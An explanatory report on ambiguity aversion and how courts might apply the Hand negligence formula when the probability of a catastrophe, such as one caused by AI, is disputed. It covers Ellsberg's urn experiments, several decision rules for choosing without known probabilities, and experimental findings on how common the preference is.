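# Ambiguity aversion and unquantifiable risk in legal decision-making

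## The negligence test and the probability it requires

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, too strong for any single estimate of the unknown probabilities to justify. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used imagined bets on coloured balls in urns to argue that many reasonable people have this preference, although the standard theory of rational choice rules it out. Legal scholars took up the subject because courts and regulators often must act on dangers whose probability nobody has measured. Some think officials should share the preference, or even guard against the worst case, while others regard it as a bias that officials should correct. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, and a court may one day have to decide whether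 a developer who left out a precaution was negligent.

That decision would fall under the law of negligence. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm. Breach means taking less care than was reasonable. The law does not require every conceivable precaution, so judges need a way to decide how much care is enough, and the best-known American test is a short algebraic formula.

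### The Hand formula

The algebra comes from *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), an appeal about a sunken barge decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside her. A deckhand and a harbormaster from the tug *Carroll* adjusted her lines, and soon afterwards all six barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* came up against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

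Was the barge's owner at fault for leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, found no general rule in the earlier cases and explained why there could be none. The owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

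B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Hand put no figures into this. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or when a harbour is crowded, and that on the other side the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". In the short days of January, with wartime traffic constantly shifting barges about, the Second Circuit thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight. It expressly decided nothing more, and left open whether he had to be there at night.

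In the calculations that follow, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the harm. Hand did not define P this way, but the award of damages is consistent with this definition. The owner recovered in full for the collision damage because a bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, as the men handling the lines would have ignored his protests. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, which a bargee would have prevented.

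The test is easy to apply when there are good records. Suppose a company rents out water heaters, and its records of many thousands of heaters show that five in every 1,000 leak badly each year. A shut-off valve reduces this to one in 1,000. The average leak does $8,000 of damage, and the valve costs $10 a year per heater. The valve therefore prevents expected harm of (0.005 − 0.001) × $8,000 = $32 a year per heater. Since this is more than the valve costs, the company breaches its duty if it leaves the valve off. If the valve cost $50 a year, the company could leave it off without breach.

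### Hand's doubt about the probability

Courts seldom have records like these, as Hand himself acknowledged. He had weighed the same factors in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), a decision that the Supreme Court reversed on other grounds. Two years after *Carroll Towing*, Hand (1949) restated the formula in *Moisan v. Loftus et al*, a case about a truck, as C = P × D, where C is care, P is probability and D is the possible injuries. He wrote that care is the only factor anyone can ever estimate in quantities, and that often even this is impossible. He added that the injuries vary within limits nobody can fix even approximately. One might in theory estimate the probability from statistics "if any statistics were available, they never are", and it changes with the severity of the injury. He concluded that all such equations are "illusory", and useful at most for showing which factor decides a given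 case.

Hand then used the equation in that way. The truck had been travelling north from Burlington, Vermont, on an April night, at over fifty miles an hour and with its headlights on low beam. Water from Lake Champlain had flooded the road and frozen. The driver saw the patch from 200 or 300 feet, took it for water, braked on it and hit a tree. His injured passenger was a guest, and Vermont law let a guest recover only for "gross" negligence. Since gross negligence differs from the ordinary kind in the size of the risk, Hand looked at probability alone. He judged that the truck had been unlikely to leave the road and affirmed the verdict for the driver. He ranked this risk below the one in *Conway*, where the negligence had counted as gross, but he did so roughly, without measuring either, and conceded that the two probabilities were conceivably "not far apart".

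"They never are" is too strong if taken literally, because the water-heater company and motor insurers do have statistics. But no insurer has a table for trucks that meet frozen lake water on an April night when the driver has been over the road once before. One could count all night-time accidents, all accidents on ice, or all accidents near that lake, and each count would give a different P. For a new technology that has never caused the harm in question, there may be nothing to count.

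### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. With risk, the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past experience, as with fire insurance. With uncertainty, there is usually no such group because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

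John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to distinguish calculable risk from uncertainty. He treated roulette as calculable, life expectancy as only slightly uncertain and the weather as only moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people must still act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation of weighted prospects.

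Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on legal decisions of this sort treats "Knightian uncertainty", "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as names for one condition, which this report calls ambiguity. A situation involves risk if we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and ambiguity if we can list the outcomes but their probabilities are unknown or disputed. One of Weisbach's examples is arsenic in drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency must set a limit even though nobody knows how harmful arsenic is below a certain dose and a study large enough to find out is not feasible.

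Ambiguity comes in degrees. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where we know that a probability lies within a range, say above 10% and below 20%, but know nothing about where in that range it lies. A range from 1.99% to 2% is nearly a case of risk, while one from 1% to 99% is nearly what he calls pure uncertainty, which has no bounds. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and bounded uncertainty, with fairly narrow bounds, is much more typical. Ignorance goes further than both, because we cannot even say what kinds of harm might occur or how large they might be, so the Hand formula lacks a value for L as well as for P.

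Some economists deny that uncertainty is distinct from risk. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices among bets would reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about motor vehicles and mysterious noises, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He borrows a sharper example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give some probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A witness can always produce a figure for P, but that doesn't settle whether the figure is good enough to make one party pay another.

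Knight thought his distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty mattered most to someone who can pool many cases, as an insurer does, so that the errors cancel out. For a person facing one isolated decision, he wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between the two: the person forms an opinion of the odds and treats it like any other probability. He doubted that an intelligent person would regard many decisions as wholly isolated, but he made an exception for a decision that staked one's whole fortune or life. A decision about precautions against catastrophe seems to fit that exception. If so, Knight's view gives some support to those who would have the court simply use its best estimate.

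### The break-even probability

Before a court worries about any of this, it should check whether the unknown probability makes a difference to the verdict. Dividing both sides of the Hand formula by L, which is positive, gives

P > B / L

B / L is the break-even probability, the reduction in the probability of harm at which the precaution pays for itself. For the water-heater valve it is $10 / $8,000, or 1 in 800. According to the records, the actual reduction is 1 in 250, but the company would lose on any figure above 1 in 800, so the court doesn't need to decide whether the true figure is 1 in 200 or 1 in 400.

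As the potential loss grows, a smaller reduction in its probability is enough to justify the same precaution. A precaution that costs $10 million breaks even if it reduces the probability of a $10 billion loss by 1 in 1,000, or that of a $10 trillion loss by 1 in a million. Verdicts about larger catastrophes therefore depend on smaller probabilities, and records are least likely to exist for estimating small probabilities of unprecedented events.

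Suppose experts disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of the $10 billion loss, which has a break-even probability of 0.1%. These figures are invented.

| Experts' estimates of the probability reduction | Expected harm prevented | Result of omitting a $10 million precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 20% | $20 million to $2 billion | Breach on every estimate |
| 0.0001% to 0.01% | $10,000 to $1 million | No breach on any estimate |
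| 0.005% to 0.5% | $500,000 to $50 million | Depends on the estimate |

The disagreement is equally wide in all three rows but affects the verdict in only one, because the verdict depends on where the estimates lie in relation to B / L. Experts who put the reduction between 0.09% and 0.11% nearly agree, yet their estimates do not settle the verdict, though in that case a mistake in either direction wastes at most $1 million.

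Regulators already reason in this way. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits, with no probabilities available within that range. The rule should go forward, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He says that the method helps so long as the uncertainty is bounded, but this slightly overstates its reach. If the rule cost $200 million, the same bounds would not show whether to adopt it. He grants that the method fails where a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more.

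Two complications that regulators face also arise in court. First, as Hand warned, the loss may be in dispute. If L could be anything from $1 billion to $100 billion, the break-even probability for the $10 million precaution ranges from 1% down to 0.01%, and the court can ignore the disagreement only if the estimates of P are all above 1% or all below 0.01%. Second, Hand noted that probability varies with severity, so a complete calculation would multiply each possible loss by the amount the precaution reduces its probability, then add up the results.

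Another complication is that experts usually estimate the probability of the catastrophe, while the formula requires the amount by which one precaution would have reduced it. A pessimist might put the catastrophe at 10% but think the omitted precaution would have removed only a thousandth of that risk, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. An optimist might put it at 0.5% but think the precaution would have halved it, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. If the break-even probability is 0.1%, the omission is a breach on the optimist's figures but not on the pessimist's.

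In the remaining case, shown in the last row of the table, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose that the court hears two experts, one at 0.005% and the other at 0.5%, and has no reason to believe one over the other. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 0.25%, which puts the developer in breach. The geometric mean, which takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude, is 0.05%, and at that probability the developer is not in breach. A court that guarded against the worse possibility would use the second expert's estimate and find a breach. The Hand formula does not include a rule for choosing among the estimates or combining them.

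## Ellsberg's urns and rules for choosing without known probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for the choice that the Hand formula leaves open. The standard one comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed postulates that he thought a rational person would accept, and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if they had given each event a probability and picked the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

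Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), challenged these postulates with two sets of bets.

### Two urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and each ball is red or black. Urn II has 50 of each colour. Urn I could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the bettor doesn't know how many. The bettor draws one ball at random and wins $100 if it is the colour they bet on.

Ellsberg asked people whether they would rather bet on red or black in each urn, and they typically had no preference. He then asked which urn they would choose for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. Most people chose Urn II both times.

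Suppose such a person thinks the probability of drawing red from Urn I is p. Choosing Urn II for the bet on red implies that p < 0.5. Choosing Urn II for the bet on black implies that 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5. No single probability satisfies both conditions. A minority chose Urn I both times, and the same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out a single probability for them too.

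Ellsberg found that many of these people still preferred Urn II for the bet on red when it held only 49 red balls. That is hard to explain if they thought p was 0.5 and picked Urn II on a whim, since they would have been giving up a bet worth $50 on average for one worth $49. Suspicion doesn't explain the choices either, since someone who thinks the organiser has put too few red balls in Urn I should be glad to bet on black from it. When people imagined having already drawn one red and one black ball from Urn I, they were a little less reluctant to use it, but they would still pay much less to draw from it than from Urn II.

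Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier. He concluded that a person who did not know the ratio would have to bet as if the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not bet that way.

### Three colours and the sure-thing principle

In the other problem, a single urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the remaining 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. There are four bets.

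| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between III and IV. They very often chose I and IV, the two bets with a known chance of winning.

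If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II implies that r > b. Preferring IV to III implies that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r. Again, no probabilities fit both preferences. The result does not depend on how much the person values money, because the bets all have the same two prizes and differ only in their chance of winning.

Taking y from both sides corresponds to Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two options should not depend on events in which both give the same result. Weisbach retells Savage's illustration of a man who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The man decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. In the urn, bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets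 III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. If we cover the yellow column, bet III looks the same as bet I, and bet IV the same as bet II, so someone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

People who choose I and IV can reply that the yellow prize affects the two bets differently. Adding it to a bet on black covers all 60 black and yellow balls, which turns a chance of anywhere from 0 to 2/3 into exactly 2/3. Adding it to a bet on red turns a chance of exactly 1/3 into anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Savage's defenders would answer that only one ball is drawn. If it is yellow, the choice made no difference, and if it is not, the person faced the same choice as between I and II. The two sides disagree about whether a person may care how well they know the chances as well as what they win.

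### People who kept their choices

Savage offered his postulates as norms that people would want to follow once they understood them, not as a description of how everyone chooses, so Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their choices in light of the postulates. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa violated them by intuition, felt guilty about it and went back to analyse the problem further. A number of people whom Ellsberg considered sophisticated and reasonable decided, after rethinking, to keep the offending choices. Ellsberg wrote that this group included Savage himself "when last tested by me", and that he had been reluctant to test Savage again.

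This is weak evidence of how common the preference is. Ellsberg reported no counts, paid nobody and described the conditions as "absolutely nonexperimental". Only later experiments measured the preference properly. But he was testing a claim about what reasonable people accept on reflection, and a few good counterexamples weigh heavily against such a claim. These counterexamples do not show that the choices are wise, since people can persist in a mistake, and Savage did not withdraw his theory. Ellsberg said he was not trying to judge whether people who chose this way were foolish, though he added that he was one of them.

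Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of the information a person has about the chances, which depends on the amount, type and reliability of that information and on whether the sources agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence or the expert opinion conflicts. For example, a court that hears a dozen well-informed experts who disagree by a factor of a hundred has an ambiguous estimate, even if it can calculate an average.

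### The weighted coin

One example can serve to compare the rules. Weisbach, paraphrasing a blog post by Nate Soares, imagines a coin that may be weighted. All anyone knows is that the chance of heads lies between 40% and 60%. A bet on heads costs $50 and pays $110 if the coin lands heads, so the bettor ends up either $60 ahead or $50 behind. A bet on tails has the same terms. Suppose that the bettor may take either bet or decline both, and values every dollar equally. If p is the chance of heads, the expected values are

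heads: 110p − 50

tails: 110(1 − p) − 50

| Option | p = 40% | p = 50% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −$6 | $5 | $16 |
| Bet on tails | $16 | $5 | −$6 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bet on heads is favourable if p is above 5/11, or about 45.5%, and the bet on tails is favourable if p is below 6/11, or about 54.5%. At least one of the bets is therefore favourable whatever p is, but nobody knows which.

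### Averaging the estimates

Under the principle of insufficient reason, we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one is more likely than another, so each of n possibilities gets a probability of 1/n. The coin has two sides, so each gets 1/2, both bets are worth $5, and the bettor should take one. Ellsberg observed that people who follow Savage's postulates tend to fall back on some form of this principle when in doubt.

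The principle's answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. If a regulator lists a new chemical as "harmless" or "harmful", the chance of harm is 1/2. If the list is "harmless", "harmful to everyone" and "harmful only to children", it is 2/3. The same problem arises with a range of numbers. The two experts at the end of the previous section estimated the probability at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) and 0.5% (1 in 200), and the break-even probability was 0.1%. A judge who treats every percentage between the two estimates as equally likely gets an average of about 0.25% and finds a breach. A judge who instead describes the probability as "1 in N" and treats every N from 200 to 20,000 as equally likely gets an average of about 0.023% and finds no breach. Both judges have applied the principle, and it provides no basis for choosing between their methods.

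The expected-value rule drops the assumption of equal likelihood and asks for weights. If the estimates are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the rule uses the single probability

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

and then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Suppose one expert says that the coin's chance of heads is 40% and another says 60%, and the bettor gives the second expert a weight of 0.7. The combined probability is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%, and the bet on heads is worth $9.40. Whatever the weights are, the better of the two bets is worth at least $5, so a bettor who follows this rule never declines.

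Savage's postulates support calculating this way, but they do not determine the weights. Two bettors, one sure that p is 42% and the other sure that it is 58%, can bet on opposite sides while both obeying every postulate. The rule also treats a 50% that comes from averaging two experts who disagree the same as the 50% of a fair coin, so it cannot produce the usual choices in Ellsberg's urns. People who think those choices are mistaken have a reason to use the rule.

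### Worst outcomes and worst expected values

Maximin ignores probabilities. It gives each option the value of its worst possible outcome,

value of a = the lowest u(a) in any possible event,

where u(a) is the utility of what the option a brings, and it recommends the option with the highest value. The worst outcome of either bet on the coin is a loss of $50, and the worst outcome of declining is $0, so the bettor declines. The bettor would also decline if heads had a known chance of 99%, or if the prize were a million dollars.

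Following maximin can mean omitting a precaution, even though the rule sounds cautious. The shut-off valve in the previous section costs $10 and makes an $8,000 leak less likely, but a leak can still happen. The worst outcome is a loss of $8,010 with the valve and $8,000 without it, so someone who looks only at worst outcomes would leave the valve off. Someone following maximin would take a precaution only if it removed the worst outcome or made it less severe. Maximin also does not explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments, because every bet there has a worst outcome of $0.

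Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), set out a rule that does explain them. It starts from a set of plausible probabilities, C. The bettor works out the expected utility of an option under every probability in C and keeps the lowest figure:

value of a = the lowest E_p[u(a)] for any p in C

Here E_p is the expected value if p is the true probability. The bettor chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. A bet on either colour from Urn I could have an expected value as low as $0, while one from Urn II always has an expected value of $50. In the three-colour problem, the lowest expected values are about $33 for bet I, $0 for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV, so a bettor following the rule chooses I and IV, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did.

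The coin bet on heads has its lowest expected value, −$6, when the probability of heads, p, is 40%. The bet on tails has the same lowest value when p is 60%. Declining is worth $0 at every p, so the bettor declines both.

Maximin and maxmin expected utility agree here and have nearly the same name, which may be why legal writing often confuses them. Weisbach describes maxmin expected utility as maximising "the minimum possible utility" within the bounds, and as a strategy for avoiding very bad outcomes. Read literally, this describes maximin. The −$6 is the average result of many bets on heads if the coin is as unfavourable as anyone thinks plausible, not the outcome of any single toss.

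The rules lead to different choices if the prize is larger. If the bets pay $130, the lowest expected value is 0.4 × $130 − $50 = $2, so a bettor who follows maxmin expected utility accepts. One who follows maximin still declines, because the bettor could still lose $50. Better information can have the same effect. If tests show that p is between 46% and 54%, the lowest expected value of a $110 bet is 60 cents, so the first bettor accepts and the second still declines. The difference matters for catastrophes. A disaster is equally bad whether its probability is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million or between 1% and 10%, but its worst expected loss is 100,000 times smaller in the first case, which matters under maxmin expected utility but not under maximin.

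Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their formula from conditions on preferences, as Savage had derived his. They kept ordinary requirements, such as that preferences be transitive, and weakened the condition corresponding to the sure-thing principle. The usual version requires that a preference between two options stay the same when we mix each of them, in the same proportions, with any third option. Theirs requires this only when the third option gives the same result whatever happens. They also assumed that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because the mixture can act as a hedge. They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the person chooses as if using the formula with some set C.

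In the coin example, a bettor could hedge by taking both bets on the same toss, paying $100 for a certain return of $110. Under maxmin expected utility, the bettor should take the pair for the sure $10 gain, even though they should reject each bet alone. They should also agree to let a second, fair coin decide which side to back, because this plan has an expected value of $5 whatever p is. But if the fair coin picks heads, the bettor then holds a bet whose lowest expected value is −$6 and would like to back out. Whether the rule supports a particular choice can therefore depend on what else the person has at stake and on when they do the calculation.

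The rule has another weakness in court. It uses only the least favourable probability in the set, however little support it has. Suppose a third expert says the chance of heads is 30%. The lowest expected value of a bet on heads falls from −$6 to −$17, even if almost nobody believes this expert. Under the expected-value rule, giving the same expert a weight of 1% would reduce an expected value of $5 by only 22 cents.

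### Giving the worst case part of the weight

Ellsberg's own proposal lies between the expected-value rule and maxmin expected utility. He thought that a person facing ambiguity could usually settle on a best estimate but might have little confidence in it. His rule gives an option the value

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value in C)

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. If the best estimate for the coin is 50%, a bet on either side is worth 5ρ − 6(1 − ρ), which is positive if ρ is above 6/11, or about 55%. With full confidence the rule becomes the expected-value rule, and with none it becomes maxmin expected utility.

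Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the worst possibilities twice. The best estimate already includes them, weighted by how likely they are, so a person who has made an estimate should use it. Ellsberg's cautious person replies that they know how little evidence the estimate rests on. They would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. Such a person acts as though the worst case were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, without actually expecting it, and gives it more weight the less they trust the estimate.

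This is a fair account of how a careful person thinks, but Ellsberg pointed out that the rule favours existing practices over innovations, perhaps even when the existing practice is very risky. This is because we usually know more about the results of what we already do than about those of something new. He thought this bias might recommend the rule to some people and discredit it with others.

Alpha-maxmin replaces the best estimate with the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the idea in 1951, and Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, discuss conditions on preferences that lead to it. The value of an option is

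α × (lowest expected value in C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value in C)

where α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α means more weight on the worst case. A bet on the coin is worth −6α + 16(1 − α), or 16 − 22α. The bettor takes a bet if α is below 8/11, or about 73%, and declines both if it is higher. There is also a version that uses the worst and best outcomes instead of expected values. It makes a bet worth −50α + 60(1 − α), and the bettor then declines if α is above 6/11, or about 55%. A legal argument that relies on "the Hurwicz rule" therefore needs to say which version it means.

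If α is 0.75, the bettor values the bet on heads as if heads had a 45% chance, and does the same for tails. The rule fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's two urns because these chances add up to only 90%. If α were below 0.5, the chances would add up to more than 100%, and the bettor would prefer the ambiguous urn, as Ellsberg's minority did.

Alpha-maxmin is less extreme than maxmin expected utility but still uses only the two ends of the range. If nineteen experts say that the chance of heads is 59% and one says 40%, a bet on heads has a lowest expected value of −$6 and a highest of $14.90. Both values would be the same if nineteen experts said 40% and one said 59%. Choosing α is also difficult because it represents how much someone dislikes ambiguity, and no fact about the coin can show that a bettor should use 0.6 instead of 0.8.

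The smooth ambiguity model takes account of the whole range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each plausible probability a weight, as the expected-value rule does. But before averaging the expected utilities, they pass them through a function φ (phi):

value of a = the sum of μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(a)]) over every p in C

where μ(p) is the weight on p. If the graph of φ is a straight line, the result is the expected-value rule. If it bends downwards (is concave), a fall in expected value hurts more than an equal rise helps, and the person is averse to ambiguity. An earlier draft by Klibanoff and colleagues gives the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets a different number from each. The manager has some view of how credible each expert is, which supplies the weights, but trusts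 these weights less than the known odds of a lottery.

One of their functions is φ(x) = −e^(−kx)/k, where e is about 2.718 and k measures the aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the bettor gives equal weight to 40% and 60%, so that a bet is worth either −$6 or $16 on average. For k = 0.05, the average of e^(−kx) is (e^0.3 + e^−0.8)/2, or about (1.35 + 0.45)/2 = 0.90. Declining gives e^0 = 1. The lower number is better because φ has a minus sign, so the bettor accepts. The bet is as good as a sure gain of about $2.12. For k = 0.2, it is as bad as a sure loss of about $2.60, so the bettor declines. The bettor switches from accepting to declining at a k of about 0.097. As k rises further, the bet's value approaches −$6, the figure that maxmin expected utility uses. Klibanoff and colleagues describe that rule as the extreme case of theirs, with infinite aversion to ambiguity.

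This model handles an eccentric expert more sensibly than maxmin expected utility does, because an expert given very little weight has only a small effect unless aversion is extreme. However, it requires more information than any of the other rules. A court would have to decide how credible each expert is, the same task that made the expected-value rule difficult, and then choose a φ. The choice of k also depends on the scale of the stakes. A value of 0.05 per dollar is moderate for a $50 bet, but for losses in the millions it makes the model almost indistinguishable from maxmin expected utility.

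### Regret

Minimax regret compares each option with what the bettor would have done with better information. The regret of option a at probability p is

(the highest expected value of any available option at p) − E_p[u(a)]

and the rule recommends the option whose largest regret over C is smallest. Savage discussed the rule as an alternative to his own theory, and the economist Charles Manski has since recommended it for choosing public policies. For the coin, it gives these figures.

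| Option | Regret if p = 40% | Regret if p = 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $22 | $0 | $22 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $22 | $22 |
| Decline | $16 | $16 | $16 |

The bettor declines. If the bettor could pick a side by flipping a separate, fair coin, the largest regret would fall to $11, and the rule would recommend doing that instead. Regret can also be measured against the best choice for someone who knew how the coin being bet on would land. The largest regret is then $110 for either bet and $60 for declining, so the rule still recommends declining.

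Suppose that nobody offers a bet on tails. If p is 40%, betting on heads does $6 worse than declining, and if p is 60%, declining does $16 worse than betting. The bettor should therefore bet on heads. Offering the bet on tails changes the decision about heads, even though the bettor does not take the bet on tails. Ellsberg noted that someone who follows this rule obeys the sure-thing principle but violates another of Savage's postulates, which requires a consistent ranking of options. A court that used the rule might reach different verdicts on the same precaution depending on which others the lawyers had mentioned.

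Minimax regret, by contrast, counts a missed gain as a loss, so it doesn't always favour doing nothing. If only the bet on heads is available, a person following maxmin expected utility would decline it, while a person following minimax regret would accept it. Weisbach suggests we might think of alpha-maxmin as a way of avoiding regret too, but that formula values each option on its own, without comparing it with the alternatives.

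### Where the set of probabilities comes from

Six people could agree on every fact about the coin and still disagree about whether to bet, because each rule requires an input that the facts don't provide.

| Rule | What someone must supply | Does the bettor take one of the two bets? |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason | A list of equally likely possibilities | Yes |
| Expected-value rule | Weights on the estimates | Yes |
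| Maximin | A list of possible outcomes | No |
| Maxmin expected utility | The set C | No |
| Ellsberg's rule | C, a best estimate and ρ | If ρ is above 55%, with a best estimate of 50% |
| Alpha-maxmin | C and α | If α is below 73% |
| Smooth ambiguity | C, weights and φ | If k is below about 0.097, with equal weights on 40% and 60% |
| Minimax regret | C and a full list of options | No, but yes if only one bet is available |

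Every rule that uses C takes it as given. This causes no trouble in the urn problems, because the experimenter promises that there are 30 red balls and 60 others, which fixes the range. Even there, Ellsberg remarked, a suspicious person may wonder whether someone has rigged the urn. In Weisbach's example, we assume that the coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. Under maxmin expected utility, the bettor's choice depends on the range we assume, since the bettor accepts a bet if the range is 46% to 54% but declines it if the range is 45% to 55%.

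Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that an observer can work out which set of probabilities a person is using if the person's choices meet certain conditions, but it does not help to find the right set. Ghirardato and colleagues call their own version of the set a person's "perception" of ambiguity, to stress that it has no objective meaning and that two people may perceive different ambiguity in the same problem. Klibanoff and colleagues add that the set in maxmin expected utility generally mixes a person's beliefs with their attitude to ambiguity. A wide set may mean that the person has little information or is very cautious, and the formula cannot separate the two.

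A judge who adopted maxmin expected utility would therefore still have to decide which estimates are plausible enough to count. In the case of the two experts, the judge would find a breach under this rule only because the set of plausible estimates includes one expert's estimate of 0.5%. If the developer persuaded the judge to exclude that expert's evidence, the only remaining estimate would be 0.005%, and the judge would find no breach under the same rule.

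## How people, insurers, judges and jurors respond to disputed risks

Maxmin expected utility fits the choices that Ellsberg's respondents reported, but he asked them about imaginary bets with prizes. A court dealing with a catastrophe considers a possible loss, usually a very unlikely one, and hears experts who contradict each other. Experimenters have since tested each of these conditions, and people do not always respond to them as they do to Ellsberg's urns.

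### How common the preference is

According to Weisbach's summary of a talk by the economist Stefan Trautmann, researchers have replicated Ellsberg's result with students, non-students, people outside the West, children and even monkeys. Trautmann nevertheless saw serious problems with the evidence and warned against treating ambiguity aversion as universal. In the published review, *Ambiguity Attitudes*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) report mixed results on what strengthens or weakens ambiguity aversion, on its psychological causes and on whether it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory.

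According to Weisbach, when the same people face both the two-urn and the three-colour problem, only about 12% are ambiguity averse. About 26% are averse to risk but not to ambiguity, and more than 60% choose almost at random. A single question cannot reveal this, because if 12% of a group always chose the known urn and the other 88% split evenly, the known urn would still get 56% of the choices. Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, also looked for differences between individuals instead of modelling one typical person, and found that the vast majority were not significantly ambiguity averse.

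Weisbach also cites an experiment by Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker in which ambiguity aversion disappeared once subjects had no reason to fear that others would think badly of their choices. If that fear causes the aversion, judges might be more averse to ambiguity than people who choose in private, because judges decide in public and a higher court may reverse them.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, tested several decision rules against each other at Harvard and University College London. They used decks of cards in place of urns. Each deck had a known share of red cards, and the rest were black or white in an unknown mixture. By varying the share of red from one question to the next, they estimated two figures for each person:

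r₁ = the share of red at which the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black

r₂ = the share of red at which the person is indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white"

Under the principle of insufficient reason, black and white are equally likely, so r₁ and r₂ should both be 1/3. The sure-thing principle requires only that they be equal. For someone who follows maxmin expected utility and considers every possible mixture, r₁ would be 0 and r₂ would be 1/2. With alpha-maxmin and an alpha of 0.75, r₁ would be 20% and r₂ about 43%.

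The principle of insufficient reason predicted people's choices substantially better than any rival, although Binmore and colleagues had expected alpha-maxmin, which they call the Hurwicz criterion, to do well. Alpha-maxmin found little support except at an alpha near 0.5, where it makes the same predictions as insufficient reason. There was still some aversion among people who were not roughly neutral to ambiguity. In the best-fitting model, people gave the answer that matched their underlying preference 90% of the time when it was the cautious answer and 80% of the time when it was not. A model with no aversion passed the looser of two statistical tests but failed the stricter one.

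This experiment may understate the aversion people would show in court. The experimenters prepared practice decks in front of participants to allay suspicion of cheating, and they mention earlier work in which people became more averse when reminded that an experimenter might deceive them. Litigants have more reason to be suspicious, because each side usually picks and pays its own experts.

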